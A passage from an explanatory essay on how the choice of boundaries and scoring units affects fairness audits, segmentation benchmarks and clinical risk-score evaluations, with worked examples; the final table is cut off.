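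In Perth and London, about a third of the small areas that one map designated would have lost that status on another. This is the relevant figure for someone who has just qualified for help and wants to know whether the boundary was responsible. The flip rate for the whole population would probably be lower, because it would also count the many people whom neither map designated.

None of these experiments shows which map is correct. Tuson and colleagues argue that a true effect exists at the smallest meaningful unit and that estimates from larger areas are biased versions of it, so researchers should use the smallest unit they can. Lee and colleagues reject the view that smaller units are inherently more valid. If a policy applies to a whole municipality, dividing the municipality into 50 pieces turns one case into 50 records, which makes it easier to find an effect that does not exist.

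The word "meaningful" narrows this disagreement, but researchers still have to decide at what level a cause operates, and they cannot learn that by redrawing boundaries. In studies of Mexico's drug violence, for example, some researchers think that killings depend on whether a town's mayor and the state governor belong to the same party. That theory requires data by municipality. A theory that inequality causes violence gives no reason to choose one unit over another until someone explains how inequality leads to violence. For a risk score, the choice of unit may depend on the kind of help intended, because a flood barrier protects a whole district while a food parcel goes to one household.

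### Measuring a classifier over many grids

A classifier's mistakes have locations too, so redrawing boundaries can change whether it appears fair. Xie, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness by "Where"*, imagine a region where a model is right about every point in the west and wrong about every point in the east. As in the four-block town, comparing north with south hides the disparity, because accuracy is 50% in both halves. A developer who wanted a good result could try many maps and publish only the best fairness score, and readers couldn't tell from that score that other maps had been tried.

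Xie and colleagues therefore calculate unfairness on many maps and average the results. They use every grid with one to five rows and one to five columns, except the grid with a single cell, which leaves 24. For one grid with m cells, the measure is

unfairness = (1/m) Σₚ d(F(p), E)

Here F(p) is the model's performance in cell p, and E is the average performance, across the cells, of an ordinary model trained without regard to fairness. The function d measures the distance between F(p) and E, for example as an absolute difference. Because E comes from the ordinary model, a new model cannot get a good result by performing equally badly everywhere.

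The imagined region shows why averaging helps. A simple measure of unfairness is the variance of accuracy across cells, which ranges from 0 to 0.25. It is 0.25 for the ten grids with two or four columns, because each cell is either entirely right or entirely wrong. It is 0.2 with five columns and about 0.17 with three, where the middle column straddles the divide. Only the four grids with a single column give zero. The average over all 24 grids is 0.18, so the disparity is still visible when the misleading maps are included.

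The researchers also trained a model to score well on this measure. Their task was to identify crops in satellite images of 6,711 square kilometres of California's Central Valley, taken in August 2018. The correct answers came from a crop map by the US Department of Agriculture. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the model's identifications that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

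F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They first trained a neural network in the ordinary way. They then repeatedly drew one of the 24 grids at random and calculated the F1 score in every cell. Cells that already met the expected score had no influence on the next round of training, and the cells furthest below it had the most. Early on, the program kept each grid for ten passes through the data. Near the end, it changed grids after every pass so that the network would not adapt too closely to the last grid.

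The table gives the overall F1 score and the disparity, which is the average distance from the expected score, summed over all 24 grids. The weighted F1 gives common crops more influence than the unweighted F1, which counts all crops equally.

| Training | Weighted F1 | Disparity | Unweighted F1 | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.572 | 1.379 | 0.377 | 0.906 |
| For one grid, 1 × 4 | 0.576 | 1.356 | 0.362 | 0.627 |
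| For one grid, 4 × 1 | 0.542 | 1.355 | 0.368 | 0.685 |
| For all 24 grids | 0.573 | 1.094 | 0.374 | 0.549 |

Training for all the grids cut the disparity by 21% on the weighted score and 39% on the unweighted score, with almost no loss of overall performance. Training for a single grid worked best on that grid. It barely reduced the total disparity on the weighted score, but on the unweighted score it achieved more than half the improvement that came from training for all the grids.

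The researchers chose their training and test points at random from the same landscape, so many test points are probably close to training points. The results therefore do not show that the method would work in another valley. The researchers also chose which grids to use, and the smallest cells cover 4% of the region, so a patch of errors covering 1% could go unnoticed in a cell's average. Scan statistics, which search many overlapping windows for unusual clusters, are better suited to finding such patches. Crop maps can influence subsidies and insurance, but the data describe land, not farmers, so the experiment cannot show whether any farmer lost money.

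### Why merging neighbourhoods makes a model look better

On some measures of error, the effect of merging areas is predictable. Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2023), in *Fair Spatial Indexing*, define the Expected Neighborhood Calibration Error, or ENCE, as

ENCE = Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) × |oᵢ − eᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of people in neighbourhood i, n is the total number of people, oᵢ is the true share of the neighbourhood's residents with the outcome, and eᵢ is their average score. The ENCE is less demanding than full calibration because it compares only averages. A model could score half of a neighbourhood's residents too high and the rest too low without raising the ENCE.

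Suppose a town has 100 people in its western half and 100 in its eastern half, and 50 people in each half will have the outcome. A model gives everyone in the west a score of 0.6 and everyone in the east a score of 0.4, so its errors are +0.1 and −0.1. If an auditor treats each half as a neighbourhood, the ENCE is (½ × 0.1) + (½ × 0.1) = 0.1. If the auditor treats the whole town as one neighbourhood, everyone's score stays the same, but the average score is 0.5, which equals the true rate, so the ENCE is zero.

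Shaham and colleagues prove that this can only go one way. For any neighbourhood N, let S(N) be the sum of its residents' scores minus the number of residents with the outcome. Multiplying the gap between the averages by the number of residents gives |S(N)|, so

ENCE = (1/n) Σᵢ |S(Nᵢ)|

If an auditor merges neighbourhoods A and B, the new neighbourhood's total is S(A) + S(B), and nothing else in the sum changes. The triangle inequality states that

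|S(A) + S(B)| ≤ |S(A)| + |S(B)|

So merging can only lower the ENCE or leave it unchanged. It falls if the model's average errors in the two neighbourhoods have opposite signs, because they offset each other. Otherwise it stays the same. In the town, S is +10 in the west and −10 in the east, so the halves contribute a total of 20 when separate and zero when merged.

The same cancellation occurs in real data. Shaham and colleagues trained models to predict whether schools in Los Angeles and Houston had an average score of at least 22 on the ACT, a college entrance test. On test data, the average prediction divided by the true rate (ideally 1) was 1.033 in Los Angeles and 0.958 in Houston, but many of the most populous ZIP codes had ratios far from 1.

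A coarse map can hide real errors, but the inequality also means that switching to the finest map available can add errors that are only noise. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of the outcome and the model gives everyone a score of 0.5, which is the best possible prediction. If each neighbourhood contains one person, the ENCE is 0.5, because every outcome is either 0 or 1. With four people in each neighbourhood it is about 0.19 on average, and with 100 people it is about 0.04. An ENCE therefore means little without the number of people per neighbourhood and the value that a perfect model would get on the same map.

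This result is consistent with the theorem that splitting a unit never raises the least possible cost of a decision. The theorem concerns what a council could achieve if it knew the true rates and could treat the parts differently, while the ENCE measures the error of existing scores. Smaller units can therefore allow better decisions and still produce a worse ENCE.

### Drawing boundaries to improve the measure

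Since the ENCE depends on the boundaries, Shaham and colleagues tried drawing boundaries that keep it low. They adapted the KD-tree, a standard way of dividing a map by cutting it in two, cutting each part in two again, and so on. The ordinary version cuts at the median, so that each side has the same number of records. Their version works as follows:

1. Lay a fine grid over the map and train a model that uses each record's cell as one of its features.
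2. For every possible straight cut along the grid, calculate S on the left and right sides.
3. Make the cut for which | |S(left)| − |S(right)| | is smallest, so that the total error is as equal as possible on the two sides.
4. Repeat this inside each part, alternating between horizontal and vertical cuts.
5. Replace each record's cell with its new neighbourhood and train the model again.

A slower version retrains the model after every round of cuts. A third version handles several predictions at once, such as test scores and employment, by taking a weighted average of their errors before choosing each cut.

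On data for 1,153 schools in Los Angeles and 966 in Houston, the new trees produced a much lower ENCE than ordinary KD-trees with the same number of rounds. This held for three types of classifier, and accuracy was about the same. Shaham and colleagues also compared their trees with the many-grid training method of Xie and colleagues, which did as well or slightly better on coarse maps but worse on fine ones.

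Ten rounds of cuts can produce 1,024 neighbourhoods, about one per school in Los Angeles, so much of the ENCE at that scale must come from individual schools. The formula for choosing cuts cannot rank them when the errors in an area add up to zero, because every cut then leaves equal and opposite totals on the two sides and gets the same value. In the town with errors of +0.1 and −0.1, the harmless cut between north and south therefore gets the same value as the one between west and east.

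A more basic objection is that the method uses the model's errors to choose the boundaries, and the ENCE then measures the errors within those boundaries. If the town's auditor replaced west and east with north and south, the ENCE would fall from 0.1 to zero, but everyone in the east would still have a score that was too low. Xie and colleagues compare the danger to gerrymandering and note that people can introduce such bias unintentionally. California's environmental screening tool, which ranks census tracts, raises a similar concern about manipulation.

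Shaham and colleagues' method retrains the model on the redrawn map, so its predictions can change along with the boundaries. An agency that must publish data by area has to draw boundaries somewhere, and it may reasonably prefer areas where the scores are right on average. But the main comparison evaluates each tree on the neighbourhoods it produced, so it cannot separate better predictions from more convenient boundaries. A stricter test would compare all the models on a map that none of them had shaped, such as ZIP codes, using schools left out of both the training and the boundary drawing.

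### Property prices in Paris

The choice among official boundaries can also matter. *Geospatial Disparities* (Fernandes Machado, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares an online service's estimates of home values in Paris with the prices of about 11,500 homes sold in 2019. The median price was €10,388 per square metre, and the average error, ignoring its direction, was €1,179. Over- and underestimates largely cancelled out, leaving an average difference of €203.

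The researchers sorted prices per square metre into five classes and calculated two measures. The first, the expected calibration error, compares the model's confidence in its chosen class with how often that class is right. The error was 0.028 for the whole city but higher in each of the 20 arrondissements, the city's administrative districts, ranging from 0.029 in the 18th to 0.188 in the 1st.

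For homes in each of the five true price classes, the second measure uses the shares that the model puts in each class. It is the largest difference between one district's shares and those for all of Paris. This was 0.070 in the 14th arrondissement and 0.637 in the 6th. The figure for the 6th may be partly due to a small number of sales in some classes. Prices are highest in the centre, on the south bank of the Seine, so few homes in the cheapest class are likely to have sold in the 6th. Because the measure is only the largest of 25 differences, a handful of unusual sales could determine it.

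To vary the scale more gradually, Fernandes Machado and colleagues used 878 small statistical areas, most with between 1,800 and 5,000 residents. They started with one area at the Champ de Mars and another at Montmartre, then added up to nine rings of neighbouring areas to each, one ring at a time. Both measures fell towards zero as the combined areas grew. Some of the fall in the second measure was inevitable, because it compares an area with the whole city and must reach zero when the two are the same. Each small area had only about 13 sales, too few to calculate either measure reliably at that scale.

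The researchers also tried adjusting the estimates, using the example of the 12th arrondissement, where the model had undervalued about 60% of the homes sold. They made the district's predicted price classes match those of the rest of the city, which raised estimates most where the model had been too low. But the correction depends on which side of the district's border a home is on, so two similar flats on opposite sides of a street could receive different adjustments.

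It is less clear whether the original errors hurt anyone. Estimates can act as anchors, so an owner who sees a low one may ask too little. But the data contain only estimates, sale prices, sizes and approximate locations, not whether the owner or the buyer saw the estimate. An error that costs the seller money may save the buyer the same amount. To find out who lost, a researcher would need to compare similar homes whose owners did and did not see an estimate before setting a price.

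## Image segmentation benchmarks and the unit of scoring

An image segmentation model sorts the pixels of a picture into regions, such as buildings, tumours or fields. The model therefore draws the boundaries itself, whereas in the experiments above researchers redrew boundaries around existing records. An agency may then use the model's regions as units, for example by counting the buildings in each district on a satellite image.

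Researchers compare segmentation models on benchmarks, collections of labeled images in which people have marked the correct regions. To score a model, they must decide whether to count pixels, objects or images, and how to combine the counts. The same predictions can get very different scores depending on these choices.

### Pooling pixels or averaging places

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and labelled regions share, divided by the area that either covers:

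IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels that both the model and the labels place in the region, FP is the number that only the model places there, and FN is the number that only the labels place there. The organisers of PASCAL VOC, an early segmentation contest, adopted IoU in 2008 (Wang, Berman and colleagues, *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, 2023). In 2007 they used the share of each class's pixels that a model got right, which ignores false positives and so favours models that mark too much.

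Pooled IoU adds up the intersection and union pixels of all images before dividing one total by the other. Averaged IoU calculates a separate score for each image, place or object and takes the mean. Suppose a model maps buildings in a planned city and in ten informal settlements, neighbourhoods whose residents often lack secure tenure and basic services. The city has 10,000 building pixels, and the model finds 9,500 of them. Each settlement has 100, and the model finds 20 of them, with no false detections anywhere. The pooled IoU is (9,500 + 200) / 11,000 = 0.88. But the IoU is 0.95 in the city and 0.20 in every settlement, so the average over the eleven places is (0.95 + 10 × 0.20) / 11 = 0.27.

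The table compares this model (A) with three others that also make no false detections. The next part explains the measure in the last column.

| Model | Found in the city (of 10,000) | Found in each settlement (of 100) | Pooled IoU | Average IoU | Panoptic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,500 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| B | 9,500 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| C | 9,500 | 50 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
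| D | 8,000 | 60 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Model B misses every building in the settlements, yet its pooled IoU is only 0.02 lower than model A's. Some algebra shows why. Let uᵢ be the number of pixels in place i that the model or the labels mark, and ū the average of uᵢ. Pooled IoU is an average of the separate IoUs weighted by uᵢ, so

pooled IoU − average IoU = cov(uᵢ, IoUᵢ) / ū

The two scores are equal if a model's IoU is unrelated to the size of the place. Pooling raises the score of a model that does better in large places and lowers it for one that does better in small places.

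The average can hide errors too. Model D has a much higher average than model A, although it misses 1,500 more pixels in the city, and the settlements have fewer than 1,500 building pixels in total. Neither score accounts for the number of people, and a roof pixel in a crowded settlement may have more people living under it than one in the planned city.

### Scoring objects and edges

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a patient has one large tumour and several small ones. *Every Component Counts* (2024) therefore proposes calculating the usual measures separately for each tumour. *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models* (2026) found that individual lesion scores were generally lower for small lesions and approached the overall score for large ones.

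Scoring objects separately is harder when a model marks all truck pixels without separating one truck from the next. Wang and colleagues could still count the pixels that such a model found or missed in each labelled truck. But a false detection belongs to no particular truck, so they approximated each truck's score by dividing the falsely marked pixels among the trucks in proportion to size.

Panoptic quality (PQ) counts whole objects. *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) introduced it to score countable things, such as cars, and uncountable "stuff", such as sky, with one measure. A predicted object matches a labelled one if their IoU is above 0.5. Then

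PQ = SQ × RQ

Segmentation quality (SQ) is the average IoU of the matched pairs. Recognition quality (RQ) is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), but here the terms count objects. TP is the number of matches, FP is the number of unmatched predictions, and FN is the number of unmatched labels.

In the table, PQ treats each place as one object. Model A matches only the city. Its predictions in the ten settlements overlap the labels too little to match, so each settlement counts as both a missed object and a false one, and RQ is 2 / (2 + 10 + 10) = 0.09. Model B predicts nothing in the settlements, so it avoids the ten false objects and gets a higher PQ than model A, even though it finds less of them. Model C finds half of every settlement but has the same PQ as model A, because an IoU of exactly 0.5 is not a match. With one more pixel in each settlement, its PQ would rise from 0.09 to 0.55.

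The matching rule also penalizes errors on stuff classes harshly. In an example from *Seamless Scene Segmentation* (2019), a street has two pavements and a model mistakes the larger one for road. PQ treats both pavements as one region, so the pavement score for that image is zero even if the model marks the smaller one perfectly. *Hierarchical Lovász Embeddings for Proposal-free Panoptic Segmentation* (2021) points out that PQ gives objects equal weight whatever their size, so a few tiny false detections can lower it a lot.

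These measures are all poor at detecting sloppy outlines around large objects. Suppose a model draws a square field two pixels too small on every side. If the field is 100 pixels wide, the IoU is 96² / 100² = 0.92. If it is 10 pixels wide, the same mistake gives 6² / 10² = 0.36. In *Boundary IoU* (2021), Cheng, Girshick and colleagues proposed comparing only the pixels of each region that lie within a set distance of its own edge. With a distance of five pixels, the large field's score falls to 0.43, while the small field's stays at 0.36 because all its pixels are near an edge. But Boundary IoU would give a perfect score of 1 to a five-pixel-wide ring that followed the large field's outline and left the middle empty.

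### How far rankings change

Someone choosing between models may care more about their ranking than their scores. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) explains when combining images at a different stage of the calculation can change that ranking. The stage does not matter if every later step is linear. But IoU is a ratio, so adding up pixels across images before dividing can rank models differently from dividing for each image first.

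In practice, the unit of scoring often has little effect on how models rank. Wang and colleagues trained 15 neural networks and tested them on 12 datasets, including street scenes and aerial images. Pooled IoU and IoU averaged over images ranked the networks in almost the same order. The choice could matter much more for individual classes. For trucks in one set of street scenes, the UNet network had a pooled IoU of 65.6% and DeepLabV3 had 81.5%. Averaged over images, their scores were 53.0% and 53.9%, a gap that chance differences between training runs could explain. UNet struggled with trucks close to the camera, which fill many pixels, but found small objects well.

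Some newer studies found larger changes in rankings, especially in which model came first. *MedSegBenchmarker* (Borst, Horn and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 11 models on skin lesions, bowel polyps and heart ultrasound, each at two image resolutions. It used the Dice score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which ranks predictions for a single image in the same order as IoU. It then scored the same predictions by pooling all pixels, by averaging over images, and by averaging over classes. The winner changed in three of the six combinations of task and resolution, and up to seven models changed place, although the full rankings still had correlations of 0.93 to 1. For heart ultrasound, at most two models changed place, and the winner stayed the same.

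Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, rescored ten algorithms that find instruments in surgical video. The original contest had combined scores over all frames. When the researchers combined them by operation, by phase of the operation or by mixtures of these, the winner changed in 80% of the rankings. No algorithm moved more than three places. The median Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.68, which, if there were no ties, means about 16% of pairs of algorithms swapped order. Changing the measure can have a similar effect. *Maximum Matching Accuracy* (2026) compared its own measure with existing ones on a benchmark of cell images, and 17% to 27% of pairs swapped order.

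The surgical result may overstate how unstable rankings usually are. Several of the algorithms had similar scores, and Reinke and colleagues ranked them by their fifth percentile, which depends on the worst frames. The data also came from only ten operations. Frames from one operation resemble each other, and when the researchers accounted for this, the margin of error for the Dice score was 2.3 times as wide. Some new winners may therefore have won by chance. On *OVEarth-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models find things in satellite and aerial images from written descriptions, rankings stayed highly consistent whether the evaluators averaged over descriptions, labelled regions or categories.

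Every model in a stable ranking may still be inadequate. On one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, the networks averaged between 46% and 60%, but all scored zero on the hardest 1% of images. In the surgical videos, median Dice scores fell by 0.34 in frames where instruments crossed. The averaging rule may therefore matter more to an agency deciding whether to use a model at all than to one choosing the best available model.

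### Which segment is correct

All of these scores rest on the assumption that the labels show the one correct region, but a click on a car's wheel could refer to the wheel or to the car. *Revisit to Segment* (2026) gives examples of mismatches between a model's output and the labels, such as a handrail versus the whole railing, and a fan's control unit versus just its knob. When only one answer is labelled, a reasonable alternative counts as an error.

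A single prompt can refer to a whole object, a part or a subpart, so Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, returns a mask, or marked region, for each. It also estimates each mask's IoU, but the mask with the highest estimate may not be the one the user wanted. *An unsupervised approach towards promptable defect segmentation in laser-based additive manufacturing* (2023) used SAM to find pores in images of printed material. Masks of the whole sample typically had the highest estimated IoU but were useless for finding pores.

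Other models offer more levels. *Semantic-SAM* (2023) makes six copies of each click, one per level of detail, and compares the resulting masks with several correct answers during training. *UnSAMv2* (2025) replaces fixed levels with a continuous setting from 0.1 to 1, which the user has to choose to get a finer or coarser region.

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to short phrases such as "striped cat", for which the model should find every example in an image. Phrases can also be ambiguous. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, and people disagree about whether a mirror includes its frame. For part of their benchmark, the researchers therefore asked three people to mark each image independently. They compared the model's answer with each person's and kept the best result, a rule they call the oracle.

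The rule makes a large difference to people's scores. The benchmark's main score multiplies a measure of whether the object is present by a measure of how well the masks match, with a maximum of 100. On images with three sets of labels, people scored 76.2 when the researchers compared the two annotators who agreed best on each image, but 55.5 when they picked the pair at random. On the whole three-annotator benchmark, which also contains many phrases for things that are not in the picture, people scored an estimated 72.8 and SAM 3 scored 54.1, both under the oracle rule.

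The oracle avoids penalising a model for a sensible reading of an ambiguous phrase. But a model could include the frame of one mirror, leave out the frame of the next, and get full credit for both by matching a different annotator each time. Someone editing a photograph can correct this with another click. The inconsistency would matter more on a map, because a district where the model includes courtyards would appear to have more building area than a similar district where it leaves them out.

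Confusion about units also affects counting. SAM 3 tends to mark both the individual objects in a group and the group as a whole, so a pile of ten apples could count as eleven. Ordinary IoU does not detect the duplicate, because one apple covers only a small part of the pile. Carion and colleagues instead divided the overlap by the area of the smaller mask, which gives 1 when one mask lies entirely inside the other. Removing duplicates this way raised an early version's accuracy on one counting test from 84.8% to 94.0%.

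### Pixel size and small fields

A satellite image divides the ground into units before a model processes it. Each pixel covers a square of fixed size, and anything much smaller than a pixel blends into its surroundings. Farm fields can be close to this limit. Corley, Kerner and colleagues (2026), in *Fields of The World*, report that the median field in their model's map of Rwanda covers 0.06 hectares. That is the area of six pixels in images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose pixels are 10 metres wide.

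In *Fields of the Planet*, Corley, Robinson and colleagues (2026) measured how much information a pixel grid loses. They drew the correct outlines of about 29,000 fields on a grid and checked which fields they could still recover as separate shapes. With 10-metre pixels, only 7.5% of fields under half a hectare could be recovered, compared with 88.3% with 3-metre pixels. For fields of at least two hectares, the figures were 96.6% and 98.1%. On the coarse grid, the line between two small fields can be wider than the gap it represents, so the fields merge. The test involved no model, so the losses came entirely from the labels.

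The researchers then trained the same type of network on Sentinel-2 images and on 3-metre images from PlanetScope, a commercial service. They also enlarged the Sentinel-2 images to a finer grid, which adds pixels but no new information. The table gives PQ on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over ten countries.

| Size of field | Sentinel-2, 10 m | Sentinel-2, enlarged | PlanetScope, 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
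| Under 0.5 ha | 5.8 | 11.8 | 15.7 |
| 0.5 to 2 ha | 25.3 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| 2 ha or more | 33.8 | 36.1 | 52.0 |

For the smallest fields, the finer grid alone produced 6.0 of the 9.9 points gained by switching to PlanetScope, but for the largest it produced only 2.3 of 18.2 points. The size of the units therefore accounted for most of the gap for small fields, while the lack of detail in the image accounted for most of it for large ones. Outlines from the enlarged images were still inaccurate. Even for matched fields, they were off by about 30 metres on average, compared with 7.4 metres for PlanetScope.

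The choice of measure affected whether the better images appeared worth paying for. By PQ, PlanetScope was ahead in 22 of 23 regions and practically tied in Portugal. By an F1 score that matches fields on the pixel grid, it was ahead in only 11 of 22. One likely reason is that labels on a coarse grid contain merged fields, so a model can merge the same fields without losing points. As Corley, Robinson and colleagues argue, a smallholder's field that merges with its neighbour is missing from the map, even if the model classifies nearly all of the field's pixels correctly.

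*The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10 m resolution* (2026) used Sentinel-2 images to outline 1.62 billion fields for 2024 and 1.55 billion for 2025. The map found 85% of field pixels on average across 24 countries with labels, but it would have scored the same if it had merged every small field with its neighbor. Its F1 scores against national records were 0.89 in Austria, 0.88 in Latvia and 0.74 in Finland. Because all three countries are in Europe, the scores are weak evidence of the map's accuracy in places such as Rwanda.

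### Minimum areas and tiles

Mapmakers often set a minimum mapping unit, the smallest area they record separately, and delete anything smaller or merge it with its surroundings. In the example of the city and the ten settlements, a minimum of 150 pixels would remove every settlement from the labels. The 200 settlement pixels that model A found would then count as false detections, giving a pooled IoU of 9,500 / 10,200 = 0.93. If the mapmakers applied the same rule to the model's predictions, the pooled and average IoU would both be 0.95. The residents' homes would still be missing from the map, but no measure calculated from those labels could show it.

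Satellite images are also too large for most models to process at once, so researchers cut them into tiles. A field that crosses the edge between two tiles can become two fields. Lavreniuk, Kussul and colleagues (2025), in *Delineate Anything Flow*, joined fields across tiles, which reduced this fragmentation by a factor of four to six.

The choice of tiles also affects average scores. In *SLUM-i*, Mukhtar, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) assembled 14,458 tiles from seven cities to test models that map informal settlements. In Lahore, Karachi and Mumbai, each tile is between 261 and 289 metres wide. In an average over tiles, a settlement that spreads over six tiles would have six times the influence of one that fits inside a single tile, and moving the grid could change how many tiles each settlement covers. In Karachi, 83% of tiles contain no labelled settlement. If a model correctly marks nothing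 in such a tile, its IoU is 0 / 0, which is undefined, and if it marks a single pixel, its IoU is zero. Leaving out the empty tiles therefore ignores false alarms in most of the city, but including those with false alarms may give a stray pixel as much weight as a missed settlement.

Many settlement benchmarks report mean IoU, which usually averages the IoU of the settlements with that of everything else. If settlements cover 5% of an area, a model that marks none of them scores 0 for settlements and 0.95 for the rest, so its mean IoU is 0.475. *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026) gives 0.86 as the mean IoU of a leading method in three African cities. That score rules out a model that finds nothing, but it does not show whether the method works as well in small settlements as in large ones. For 12 cities, the same study tests estimating how much of each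 pixel a slum occupies instead of giving the pixel a yes-or-no label.

Results by city are more informative, though they still depend on the labels. In four of the seven cities, one version of Mukhtar and colleagues' method, trained with labels for 30% of the tiles, matched or beat a model trained on all the labels. The benchmark has 4,363 tiles for Karachi but only 35 for Medellín. Medellín's labels are less than 75% complete, so a model would lose points for correctly identifying an unlabelled settlement there.

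Even complete labels would show only where a settlement is. Mukhtar and colleagues note that the labels do not record whether residents have secure tenure or basic services. Benchmarks also do not measure the effects of mapping errors. If a health service uses the map to plan vaccinations, children in a missed settlement may go without, but if a city uses it to plan demolitions, being missed may protect the residents. Researchers could investigate such effects by comparing vaccination or eviction records for settlements on the map with those for similar settlements missing from it.

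## Audits of risk scores across coarse and fine social groups

An auditor who compares a risk score across racial groups has to choose how finely to divide the population. Coarse groups are broad categories such as "Asian", and granular groups are the narrower ones inside them, such as "Korean" and "Indian". If a score is too high for one granular group and too low for another, the errors can cancel out in the coarse group, as they can when an auditor merges neighbourhoods. US health records often give only a patient's coarse racial group, so few researchers have been able to check how often this happens.

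### Emergency visits in Boston

In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) studied 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 adults to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients there report their own race, choosing either a coarse category or a more specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers compared four coarse groups with the 26 granular groups inside them.

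They tested predictions of three outcomes: admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), death in hospital or a move to intensive care within 12 hours (6%), and a return to the emergency department within three days (3%). Two of the five risk scores, the National Early Warning Score and Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage, were existing formulas that combine age and vital signs. The researchers trained the other three, one for each outcome, on 64 features such as age, medical history and the patient's main complaint.

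They measured performance by the false positive rate, the false negative rate, AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

In 34 of the 48 combinations of outcome, metric and coarse group (three outcomes, four metrics and four groups), the trained model performed significantly differently for at least one granular group than for its coarse group. For the false positive rate, this happened in all 12 combinations. All three models had a lower AUPRC for Brazilian patients than for the coarse White group, which includes them.

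Movva and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each metric across the four coarse groups. They then did the same across the granular groups inside each coarse group and averaged the four results. Variation within coarse groups was larger than variation between them for 9 of the 12 pairs of outcome and metric, and in some cases more than twice as large.

Results for small groups vary more by chance, which could have produced this pattern. To check this, the researchers randomly removed patients from the coarse groups until they were, on average, as small as the granular ones. Variation within groups was still larger for the same nine pairs.

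The comparison gives every group equal weight, so the 250 Cuban patients count as much as the 4,169 Puerto Rican ones. It therefore shows how much the categories differ, not how many patients the differences affect. Most patients had also reported only a coarse category, and the researchers treated these people as a granular group of their own within each coarse group. Their counts give the following shares:

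| Coarse group | Patients | Granular groups | Patients who reported only the coarse category |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 125,682 | 6 | 93% |
| Black | 32,096 | 4 | 79% |
| Asian | 11,211 | 5 | 45% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 13,547 | 11 | 15% |

(The slightly different percentages in the paper's text match shares of visits, not patients.) Some of these people may not identify with a narrower group, while others may not have found theirs on the form or known they could report it. Four of the 26 granular groups, containing 82% of the patients, are therefore mixtures of unknown composition.

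The significance tests for the trained models are also probably too lenient. The researchers randomly split the patients 1,000 times, trained each model on 30% and tested it on the other 70%, and used the spread of the results as the margin of error. Any two test sets share about 70% of their patients, so the results vary less than they would across separate samples. For a simple average, the spread is only √(1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.55 times as wide as it should be. The tests of the two existing scores used a method without this problem, and they also found significant differences within coarse groups.

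### Why performance differed

Group size correlated significantly with only two of the four metrics for return visits and with none for admission or critical illness, even though a model might do worse for small groups because it learned from few patients like them. Outcome rates were more closely related to performance. Across granular groups, they had correlations of 0.56 to 0.88 with AUPRC and the two error rates. For example, Brazilian patients needed admission less often than White patients as a whole, and the model made more false negatives and fewer false positives among the Brazilian patients.

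An accurate score can produce the same pattern. Suppose every patient has either a 70% or a 20% chance of admission, the score equals that chance, and the hospital flags everyone above 50%. In one group, half the patients have the higher risk. Out of 100 patients, 45 need admission and the score misses 10 of them, a false negative rate of 22%. In another group, a fifth have the higher risk, so 30 out of 100 need admission and the score misses 16, a rate of 53%. The false positive rates are 27% and 9%, respectively. A difference in error rates therefore doesn't prove that a score is wrong for either group.

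Outcome rates don't fully explain the differences in performance, since AUROC also varied between granular groups and was not correlated with outcome rates. Movva and colleagues found that the groups also differed in their medical conditions and in how features predicted risk. Hypothyroidism was nearly three times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients. In three of the four coarse groups, the relationship between a nurse's rating of a case's urgency and critical illness differed significantly between granular groups. Adding a fixed number of points for each granular group would not correct this, because it would not change the ranking of patients within each group.

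The evidence on calibration is weaker. For 8 of 12 combinations of coarse group and outcome, at least one granular group's calibration error differed significantly from that of its coarse group. But the researchers sorted patients into ten bins by score and averaged the bins' absolute errors. Chance makes this average larger in small groups. For example, the 774 visits by Korean patients leave about 54 per bin for testing, so even a perfectly calibrated admission score would show an error of about four percentage points.

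All the patients came from one hospital, so the results for Brazilian or Korean patients may not hold in other cities. The study measured errors in old records and did not measure harm. The researchers built three of the five scores for the study, so errors in those three cannot have affected anyone's treatment.

### Later audits of heart-risk equations

Two later audits examined a similar question for a different score, though neither repeated the Boston study. Both tested PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association introduced in 2023 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Doctors use such estimates when deciding whether to recommend preventive treatment. PREVENT does not use race as an input.

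In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared predictions of cardiovascular disease with the records of 542,848 adults in Southern California. The basic equation predicted 18% more disease than occurred among Asian adults overall. The excess was 39% for Korean adults but 4% for Southeast Asian adults other than Vietnamese. Among Pacific Islanders, the equation predicted 14% less disease than occurred. Official data have often put Asian people and Pacific Islanders in one category, where the much larger Asian group would hide this underestimate.

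Yan, Bacong and colleagues tested the PREVENT equations on data from 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California (*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, 2025). Predicted risk exceeded observed risk by 23% for Japanese patients and 54% for Chinese patients, but the researchers called the differences within Asian and Hispanic groups small and concluded that the equations worked well.

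The published figures allow a comparison like the one in Boston. The table gives standard deviations across coarse groups and across the granular groups inside them. The C statistic is the chance that, of two patients, the one who became ill sooner had the higher predicted risk. The calibration slope is 1 when observed risk rises at the same rate as predicted risk.

| Audit and measure | Between coarse groups | Within coarse groups |
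|---|---|---|
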